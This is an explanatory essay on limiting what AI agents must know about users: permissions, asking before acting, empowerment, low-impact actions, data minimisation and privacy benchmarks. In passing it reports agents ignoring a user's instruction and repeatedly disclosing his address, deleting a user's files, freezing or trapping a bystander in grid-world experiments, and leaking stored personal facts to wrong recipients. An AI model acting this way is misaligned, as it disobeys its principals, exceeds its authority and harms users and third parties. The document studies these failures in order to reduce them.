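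*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why phone permission systems suit agents badly. Some phone permissions take effect when someone installs an app, which assumes that the developer knows in advance what data the app will need, but an agent often finds that out only in the middle of a task. Others are requested through prompts when the app needs access, and an agent needs access so often that the prompts would be constant. In the paper's study of 205 participants, people also often granted too much or too little access.

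The proposed remedy is a program that predicts what the user would permit, based on the user's past decisions and those of similar people. It was right 66.9% of the time with no history of the user's decisions, and history from just one to four requests improved that by 10.8%. The full system reached 85.1%. This spares the user many prompts, but it again requires a profile of the user, and about one prediction in seven is still wrong.

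Permissions and instructions also protect people only if the agent obeys them. Politis reports that after Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address, he had some friends test it, and Muse gave the address to five more people. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) found similar failures in simulated bookings by 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The user's standing instructions named two personal details that the agent had to ask about before sharing, but in 22% of the bookings it sent such a detail without asking. A developer could prevent this with a program that blocks any message containing a listed detail until the user approves it. The program would need the list of details but not the user's reasons for caring about them.

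### Asking when it is worth the interruption

An agent that can ask does not need a complete record of permissions, but it has to decide when a question is worth the user's time. Suppose an agent acting for a seller could send her address to a buyer. Sending it benefits her by 2 units if she welcomes it and harms her by 50 if she does not, while answering a question is a burden of 1. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that she would welcome it.

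| Choice | If welcome (90%) | If unwelcome (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the address | 2 | −50 | −3.2 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should ask, even though she would probably say yes. If p is the chance that she welcomes it, sending yields 52p − 50 on average and asking yields 2p − 1. Sending is better than asking only when p is above 98%, and asking is better than doing nothing only when p is above 50%. The 98% threshold is 1 − 1/50, where 1 is the loss from asking and 50 is the loss from a mistake. If the loss from a mistake were only 5, the agent could act without asking whenever p was above 80%.

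Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule:

net value of a question = value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now − cost of the question

In the example, an agent that asks first sends the address in the 90% of cases where she agrees, which is worth 1.8 on average. Without asking, its best choice is to do nothing, which is worth 0. Subtracting 1 for the question leaves a net gain of 0.8 from asking.

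The probability in this rule is still a kind of model, but it can describe people in general. If a survey shows that 90% of sellers are happy to send their address, the agent should ask every seller, and it needs no information about the individual. In this example, an agent that already knew each seller's answer would score 1.8 on average, compared with 0.8 for one that asks, so even a perfect profile would save only the 1.0 lost by asking.

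An average can still mislead the agent about the size of the harm. Suppose 99% of sellers welcome sending the address, 0.9% would lose 50, and 0.1% are hiding from someone dangerous and would lose 5,000. An agent that assumed a loss of 50 for everyone who objects would send the address without asking, since 99% is above the threshold. But with the larger losses included, sending it without asking loses 3.47 on average, while asking first gains 0.98. The agent has to know that some sellers are in danger, but it doesn't have to know which ones.

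*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) refers to a classic analysis that compared inaction, dialogue and automated execution in much the same way. The paper adds that a question has no value as information unless its answer would change the agent's beliefs, what it has authority to do, or the quality of its later options. Authority belongs on that list because, as with the patient preference predictor, an agent can correctly predict what Robb would approve without having his approval.

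### How well language models ask

Language models made it practical to ask people about their preferences in ordinary conversation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li and colleagues (2023) had models ask people open-ended questions about their preferences, then use the answers to decide new cases. Earlier methods required people to write out their preferences unaided or to judge a series of examples. People often can't describe what they want until someone asks about a case they hadn't considered, so a conversation has an advantage over a settings page.

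More recent work focuses on when to ask. In a method by Dong and colleagues, a language model assigns probabilities to what the user might mean, simulates the possible answers to each question and estimates how much they would improve its decision. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping with details removed from the request. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. The method requires no tuning, but someone still has to set the penalties for mistakes and questions. In the flight task, the agent also started with five of the user's earlier choices, which are in effect a small profile.

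*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also takes into account that a user can correct the agent afterwards. Its assistant, REVOIR, compares the value of asking first with that of acting and perhaps being corrected. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Asking every time did about 6% worse than REVOIR. When corrections were easy to make, REVOIR often acted at once because asking first would have gained nothing. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning.

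The users in these household tasks were language models playing people, and REVOIR still left more than 40% of their preferences unmet. It also keeps a list of weighted guesses about what the user wants and updates it after every message. This list is a model of the user's intent, but it concerns one request, and the method doesn't require the agent to keep it afterwards.

Asking more often is not the same as asking well. In Liu's test, one simple program asked only the questions that the user's rules required and handled every booking correctly. Another asked before every step and did equally well, but put 2.12 unnecessary questions to the user per booking. Among the language models, those that served the user better generally asked fewer unnecessary questions:

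| Agent | Bookings handled correctly | Unnecessary questions per booking | Required questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 82% | 0.03 | 82% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33% | 2.44 | 66% |

Liu tested only open-weight models and turned off extended reasoning in those that had it, so the strongest commercial agents may do better. The simulated user also made asking look easier than it is, because it always had a clear preference and gave a complete answer.

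Real users get tired of questions and, as Meta's executives fear, may start approving requests by reflex. In the address example, asking becomes worse than leaving the buyer waiting once the seller approves about one in six of the requests she would object to. If she approves half of them, asking yields −1.7 on average. An agent should therefore weigh how much each question will reduce the reliability of later answers, as well as how much of the user's time it will take.

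The agent could ask fewer questions by asking once and remembering the answer. Because it would reuse the answer, "May I give your address to buyers after you have approved the sale?" would have been a safer question for Robb than "May I message buyers?"

### Keeping people's options open

A helper can sometimes be useful without knowing what someone is trying to do. A person who clears boxes from a corridor helps everyone who uses it, wherever they are going. Researchers measure this kind of help with empowerment, which is how much a person's actions influence what happens next. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase empowerment without giving them any information about the person's goal.

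Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, define the quantity the assistant tries to maximise as

empowerment = E[ Σ γ^t × I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t) ]

Here s_t is the situation at time t, a_t is the person's action, and s⁺ is a situation at some later time. As in an assistance game, γ makes later terms count for less and E is an average. The term I is mutual information, which measures how much the person's action reveals about what will follow:

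I(a; s⁺ | s) = average of log₂[ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

Suppose a woman is equally likely to take either of two doors, which lead to different rooms. Before she chooses, each room has a probability of 1/2, and afterwards one has a probability of 1. The ratio is 2, so her choice carries one bit of information. If both doors lead to the same room, her choice makes no difference and the measure is 0. An assistant could raise the measure by unlocking a door to a third room, without knowing which room she wants.

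Myers and colleagues tested their method in a grid world, where a simulated person walks to a goal and the assistant can move obstacles. With two obstacles, it eventually did about as well as the older *AvE* method. With more, it did much better, while *AvE* did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They also used Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare meals together. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

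| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and colleagues' method | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the partner's goal | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| *AvE* | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen. But the assistant that tried to infer its partner's goal did about as well as a random one in two kitchens and far worse in the third. The experiment, which involved no real people, therefore shows an advantage over one weak form of inference.

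The researchers also prove that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, empowerment sets a minimum on how well people do on average at reaching their goals. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over every situation the world could be in. This lets the method avoid inferring an individual's goals, but the assumption is implausible. Hardly anyone wants to own forty keyboards or have their address known to strangers, and an assistant that treats all outcomes as equally likely to be wanted would put effort into making those possible too.

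Some good choices reduce a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that only counted options might discourage them from having the child. It might also discourage a seller from accepting an offer for her keyboard, because she would lose the option of keeping it.

### Leaving decisions to the person

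In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that help programmers write code. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to write only what is predictable and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. To build the training examples, they used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation of a program was, then selected the longest one whose probability was above a threshold.

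With a simulated programmer, this raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over assistants trained on continuations of other lengths. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred the new assistant to an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. Participants' ratings of how relevant the suggestions were did not differ by a statistically significant amount. All the tasks were competitive programming problems.

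An agent built this way could sell a keyboard fairly well. It would write the listing, tell buyers that the item is still available, and stop when it had to accept or refuse an offer, which is roughly what Robb wanted. But the method still needs a model that predicts what people will do, even if not why they do it, and how predictable an action is doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. Most sellers send their address after agreeing on a pickup, so the agent would treat this as routine and also send the address of the woman in hiding. The act-or-ask rule protects her better because it considers the size of the possible harm.

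Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure the empowerment of agents themselves to assess how capable they are. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would seek power in general, so the objective has to specify whose options count.

### When helping one person traps another

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to the grid world. The user and the bystander each walk to their own goals among walls and boxes, and the assistant serves only the user. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities the assistant might have, and trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal. They then counted how often the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted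 at random.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal. Others left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to infer.

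This is a problem for defenders of the modelling requirement, because the assistant that modelled its user did more harm to the bystander, and the difference was significant in the last two rows. They can reply that it modelled only the user and that a full version of the requirement would cover the bystander too. But the experiment also suggests a remedy that doesn't require modelling anyone's goals. The researchers trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment and compared it with the assistant that served only the user. In the 106 layouts where the user's assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one improved the bystander's position in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest.

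The improvement left the user significantly worse off. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't determine what the weights should be. A user who pays for an agent may expect more than half of its consideration, and a neighbour may reply that payment doesn't entitle anyone to block her door. Like Robb's neighbours, the user and the neighbour need a standard that both could accept, and a measure of influence doesn't provide one.

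### Preferring actions that can be undone

An agent that is unsure what someone wants can choose actions that will do little damage if it guesses wrong. Summer Yue of Meta described how the agent OpenClaw deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios's report on the launch of another agent, Muse. An agent that moved files to a folder for later deletion would not have needed to know which ones she valued.

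An agent also has less reason to ask when a mistake can be undone. In the address example, a mistake loses 50 because the address can't be taken back once a stranger has it. If the agent were instead choosing a photo for the listing, and the seller could replace a bad one at a loss of 3, acting on a 90% guess would yield 1.5 on average, while asking would still yield 0.8. The agent could then act without asking whenever it was more than 67% confident. An agent can also often find a safer version of a risky action. Muse could have told the buyer that the keyboard was available and left out the address until Robb replied.

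Researchers have tried to build this caution into an agent's objective by subtracting a penalty for side effects. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to measure these effects. Relative reachability is based on which situations remain attainable, compared with what would have happened otherwise. An agent that smashed a vase would be penalized under this measure because nobody could restore the vase. Attainable utility preservation is based on the agent's own ability to achieve a set of additional goals, which stand in for the many things someone might care about.

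Neither measure requires a profile, but a designer still has to decide which changes count. Sending a stranger the user's address, for example, moves nothing physical. An agent would register it as a loss only if its description of the world included what strangers know about the user, and a designer who includes that has already judged that people care about it. If the designer counts every change, the agent will also treat harmless changes, such as a new entry in a log file, as losses.

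Judging an agent by low impact also makes inaction look better than it is. The assistants that left the bystander in the corner changed nothing for her, so a side-effect penalty measured against doing nothing would not have penalized them for leaving her there. An agent that lets a prescription run out because ordering medicine costs money is just as cautious by this measure. People also often hire an agent to do something that can't easily be undone, such as a sale, which the agent must eventually complete or hand back to the user.

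Reading someone's data can be irreversible as well. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds. The user can revoke access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has seen. By the standard of low impact, an agent should hesitate before studying its user's messages to serve him better.

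### What the methods remove and what they hide

| Method | Knowledge of the individual it still needs | Assumptions about people that its designer makes |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What the user has allowed | Which distinctions users will care about |
| Asking | The answer to the question | How likely people are to object, and how much a mistake or an interruption costs them |
| Empowerment | Usually the person's actions, as they happen | Which outcomes people might want, and whose options count |
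| Low impact | Almost none | Which changes matter, and what counts as doing nothing |

Each method removes most of the personal profile, and asking does so with the least sacrifice, since the agent learns only what it needs for the decision at hand. The methods still contain, less visibly, a model of people in general in their thresholds, penalties and wording of permissions. This is much less intrusive, because a penalty of 50 for an unwelcome disclosure contains no information about any particular seller. Regulators and users could also inspect the penalty and argue that it is too low, which they can hardly do with millions of separate guesses about individuals. But the penalty can be wrong for many people at once, and nobody will notice if Meta sets it privately.

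These approaches, including low impact and empowerment, don't help an agent choose well among options that are all permitted, safe and easy to change. To recommend a film or pick a train seat, the agent needs to know something about the user's taste. It can ask, but a user who has to answer the same question every week will want the agent to remember the answer. An agent that remembers has begun to build a profile of the user, though only from what the user chose to tell it.

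## Ways to limit what an agent learns and keeps

Developers can let an agent learn some things about people while limiting what it collects, how long it keeps that information and whom it shares it with. For example, an agent that remembers which train seat its user likes does not also need the user's medical letters.

### Collecting only what the task needs

Under the GDPR's data minimisation rule, a company may process only the personal data that its purpose requires. An agent arranging a keyboard pickup needs the seller's address and free evenings, but not his bank statements. The rule gives strong protection because nobody can steal, sell or misread data the agent never collected.

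A rule that limits data to a stated purpose is weak because the company chooses the purpose. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, point out that companies tend to define purposes broadly, such as "improving services", and almost any data can help with that. They would tie the rule to the task the user requested and require informed consent for anything beyond it.

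This works well for a keyboard sale but less well for a request such as "keep on top of my email", which doesn't specify what data the agent needs. An agent may also carry facts from one part of a job into another, and its designers often have to give it access to tools before anyone knows what the job will involve. Kochar and colleagues describe AirGapAgent, which puts a filter between the agent and the user's data. The filter still has to determine what the task requires, but it passes on only that data, so a stranger who tricks the agent can't extract the rest.

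Data minimisation also conflicts with the most demanding version of the modelling requirement. Almost anything a person does is evidence of what they value, so if the agent's task is to learn their values, nearly all their data becomes necessary. The rule therefore limits an agent only if its task is narrower.

### Keeping a summary instead of the history

An agent could read a person's history once, write a short description of their values and delete the rest. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested how much such a description preserves. One language model read some of a person's ratings, such as which comments they found toxic, and described the values that might explain them. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings from the description alone. The researchers compared its errors with those of a model that saw the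 original ratings and one that knew nothing about the person:

share preserved = (error knowing nothing − error with the profile) / (error knowing nothing − error with the ratings)

For example, if the original ratings reduce the error from 1.00 to 0.80 and the profile reduces it to 0.85, the profile preserves 75% of the useful information. The best profiles preserved more than 70% on each of four large data sets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. In the moral judgements data set, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, so it contains no individual people.

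An agent may not need a separate profile for each person. On the opinion and toxicity data, assigning each person to one of eight shared profiles worked about as well as using individual ones, so an agent could store only which of the eight best fits its user. The shared profiles preserved much less on the other two data sets.

A person can read and correct a short description, but hardly ten years of email. A seller who found the line "relaxed about strangers at the door" could delete it. The edit should also have the expected effect. When Sorensen and colleagues showed the language model Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions, it matched the profiles to the right predictions 80–96% of the time, depending on the data set. They did not test whether people could do the same, or whether people felt the profiles represented them.

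A summary can be more sensitive than the history it replaces. A snoop might need to read hundreds of messages to work out that a man has lost his faith, but could learn it from one line of a value profile. That line could also be wrong. Several sets of values can explain the same ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may choose among them arbitrarily. Once the agent has deleted the history, nobody can check the profile against it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may be better for people to create their own profiles, for instance through an interview, and choose what to reveal. The agent would then not need to read the history.

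### Where the memory is and how long it lasts

If an agent stores its profile on the user's own device, a break-in at the company can't expose millions of profiles at once. Kochar and colleagues point out that someone whose agent runs locally can also inspect the device to confirm that the agent hasn't kept a session, while someone with a cloud-hosted agent has to trust the company. But many agents on phones and laptops send personal facts to a language model in the cloud with each request.

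Encrypting a stored profile with a key that only the user holds protects it from thieves and curious employees. Like local storage, encryption does not stop an agent from putting a fact in the wrong message, because the agent has to read the profile to use it.

Expiry dates limit how much an agent accumulates, but companies rarely delete "temporary" chats as soon as they end. Kochar and colleagues found that Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days, Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours. A single expiry date also works badly for an agent's memory, because the agent could delete a buyer's phone number the day after the pickup but needs to remember its user's peanut allergy.

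### Facts that reach the wrong person

Even an agent with good reason to store a fact can share it with the wrong person. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ten invented users. On average, each user had 147 facts in the agent's memory and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms to a doctor. The average task called for about 7 of the facts, while about 84 were inappropriate to share. GPT-5 labeled the facts for each task by answering as three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers used only the labels on which all three agreed.

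Each model attempted every task five times. The table shows how many facts reached at least one wrong recipient, out of those the model should sometimes have withheld. It also shows how many of the necessary facts the model included.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
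| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one attempt at a single task, and 9.6% after one attempt at each of 40 tasks. Small risks add up over time. A fact with a 1% chance of leaking in any given message has a 33% chance of leaking at least once in 40 messages.

Some of the leaks were bizarre, such as a message telling a landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended and another telling an emergency room about a withheld bonus. More often, GPT-5 chose the right subject but included too much detail. It gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14% of those it should have withheld. Stricter instructions reduced the leaks but also made the messages omit more of the necessary information.

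The experiment also supports collecting less information. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more inappropriate facts to GPT-5's memory without changing the number of necessary ones, leaks rose steadily but the messages became no more complete.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their instructions may have encouraged leaks by telling them to consider the stored memories when writing a response. Training can also reduce leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that kept a small model's leaks below 5% after 48 tasks on the same test, compared with about 26% for the untrained model. But other training can make leaks more likely. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model trained to be more helpful could bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A developer therefore has to repeat the privacy tests after every update, even one unrelated to privacy.

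### Knowing norms in order to respect them

To keep a suspended licence out of a letter to a landlord, an agent has to know that landlords shouldn't hear about it. If privacy depends on the norms of each setting, as contextual integrity holds, an agent can't respect privacy without knowing some of those norms. The agent might have to intrude on its user to find out what he considers intrusive, which looks circular for the same reason that studying non-users did.

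*Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats privacy as an assistance game in which the agent must infer how the user weighs the benefits of disclosure against the risks. The agent explains the options, then learns from the user's response. Learning from a direct answer is fairly harmless. But Zhang and colleagues would also let the agent learn from indirect signs, such as a user rewording his requests to be less specific, and perhaps from physiological signals. A user who became vague to protect his privacy would then give the agent more information about himself.

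An agent can avoid the circularity by learning its first norms from people who agreed to teach it. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) paid 599 people from more than 20 countries to judge invented cases, so nobody had to hand over real messages. Each participant read a short story, a user's instruction and two messages that an agent might send. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, chose the better one and explained why. Together, the participants produced 3,516 sets of judgements on 1,350 pairs of messages.

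The researchers used these judgements to train small language models. Each model writes four messages for a case, and a fixed copy of it compares them in pairs. The researchers give the copy people's judgements of the two original messages in that case as guidance. Messages that do well in the comparisons get a higher reward, so the model learns to write similar ones. An empty message would leak nothing, so the researchers also penalise very short messages.

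Here are some of the results on 200 cases that the researchers held back from training. Two language models with access to the human judgements scored the messages.

| Model | Leaked something | Omitted something relevant | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
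| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, after training | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Training halved the small model's leaks without making it omit more, but two-thirds of its messages still leaked or omitted information. The trained models also improved on the *CIMemories* test. Without any training, an instruction to protect privacy reduced GPT-5.5's leaks to 14.5%. In one leak, GPT-5.5 had included a charity's bank balance in a grant request that needed only the event's budget. All these rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers kept only cases where language models had already leaked something.

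People often disagreed about what counts as a leak, with two participants giving the same answer 78% of the time. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some of this disagreement may be legitimate and that a single reward obscures it. Because general norms poorly predict what individuals will share, an agent trained this way would still have to ask its user about contested cases. But it could recognise many of them without studying the user first.

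### What users can control today

Kochar and colleagues sort the controls that users should have over agents into five groups:

- **Presence:** whether an agent may be on someone's device or run in the background.
- **Collection:** what it may gather, including traces such as text the user deletes before sending.
- **Use:** whether a company may use the data for advertising, inference or training, pass it to other agents, or let its staff read it.
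- **Persistence:** whether the agent may stay after a task, start new activity unasked or spread to other apps.
- **Autonomy:** which decisions it may make alone.

In October 2026 the researchers compared this list with the documentation of 22 large technology and AI companies. Four had no suitable product, which left 30 products from 18 companies. Of the 29 products to which the question applied, only 14 had a documented way to opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising. Seven of 29 let users refuse the use of their data for analytics or product improvement, and 6 of 30 let them refuse human review. For 60% of the settings, the documentation did not give the default. The audit relied on documentation for users in the United States, so Europeans may have more controls, and some documented controls may not work.

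To find out whether better controls were feasible, the researchers built eight prototypes:

| Task | Without the user's privacy settings | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | Saves the trip to a profile | Keeps nothing after the conversation |
| Answering a medical question | Sends the conversation to analytics, model training and a drug advertiser | Sends it to none of them |
| Office work | An update adds an email tool and a behaviour tracker | Both stay off until the user approves |
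| Comparing products | Publishers and the AI provider log every query | Cooperating publishers stop, but the provider's log barely changes |
| Searching the web | Builds a profile of the user's health, money and housing | Still draws the inferences but doesn't keep them |
| Polishing an email | Keeps the draft, the editing history and its inferences | Keeps none of these |
| Suggesting restaurants | Recalls from an earlier session that the user is vegetarian | Forgets the earlier session |
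| Booking a trip | Takes four of six actions without approval | Asks first, and declines if the user is away |

Four of the prototypes gave the user the same itinerary, answer, search results or email with or without the extra data. The restaurant assistant is less convenient without it, since the user has to mention being vegetarian again.

The prototypes that pass data between agents attach the user's preference to each message. Existing protocols have no standard field for this, so the researchers used a general-purpose one. An agent further down the chain can ignore the preference, as a publisher could in the product comparison. The prototypes show that companies could build these controls, but making companies obey them would take a law or an enforceable standard.

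### A guardian for routine decisions

Few people will work through dozens of settings for every service. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes a second agent that handles consent for them. It would read a site's privacy policy, compare the site's use of data with the user's attitudes, and decide routine requests itself. For example, it might accept analytics cookies on a news site for someone who doesn't mind them. When the policy is unclear or the risk is high, it would explain the problem and let the user decide. It could also recommend a different site. Users could review its reasons and overrule it.

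One objection is that the guardian needs its own profile of the user. Freiberger concedes that records of someone's browsing and consent choices could reveal their values and worries, so he would keep the profile on the user's device and store only general patterns, without a detailed history. Such a profile reveals much less than a mailbox, but it would still interest anyone looking for people who accept every consent request.

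A small profile may also predict badly. Freiberger would start from broad types such as "Unconcerned" and "Fundamentalist", which resemble those in an older questionnaire, the Westin Privacy Index. Zhang and colleagues say there is no evidence that the Westin categories reliably predict how people react to specific situations. If the profile did predict badly, the guardian would have to ask more questions or collect more data.

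It is also unclear whether the guardian's decisions would count as consent, which the GDPR requires to be specific and freely given. Freiberger replies that the guardian supports the user's decisions and is not a legal proxy. That description fits the cases the guardian passes to the user better than the ones it decides alone. He does not report a test of the design.

People seem willing to delegate some of this work. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, showed 116 Americans storyboards of nine privacy agents. The three favourites all cleaned up information that people had already shared, with partial or full autonomy. One of them would check in with its user from time to time and adjust old posts to match their current preferences, so it would need access to the posts its user now regrets.

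### Who sets the limits

A user might also want an agent to adapt to them in ways that harm others. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk et al., 2023) addresses this by proposing three tiers of restrictions and requirements for personalised language models. Governments and international bodies set the outer limits, organisations that provide the models add their own, and users personalise a model within both. The framework mainly restricts how a model may behave, so a company could follow it and still know a great deal about its users.

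The audit by Kochar and colleagues found limits of all three kinds, though it did not test products against these tiers. Users can change settings, companies impose their own rules, and the law overrides both. Company rules and laws do not always favour privacy. Google keeps everything that passes through Gemini's developer interface for 55 days to detect abuse, and OpenAI may keep deleted chats beyond its usual 30 days to meet legal obligations. But California gives consumers a legal right to opt out of the sale and sharing of their data. Fewer than half of the products documented a way to do so, though a company that neither sells nor shares data would not need one.

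The outer tiers matter most to people who don't use the agent, since they have no settings of their own to change.
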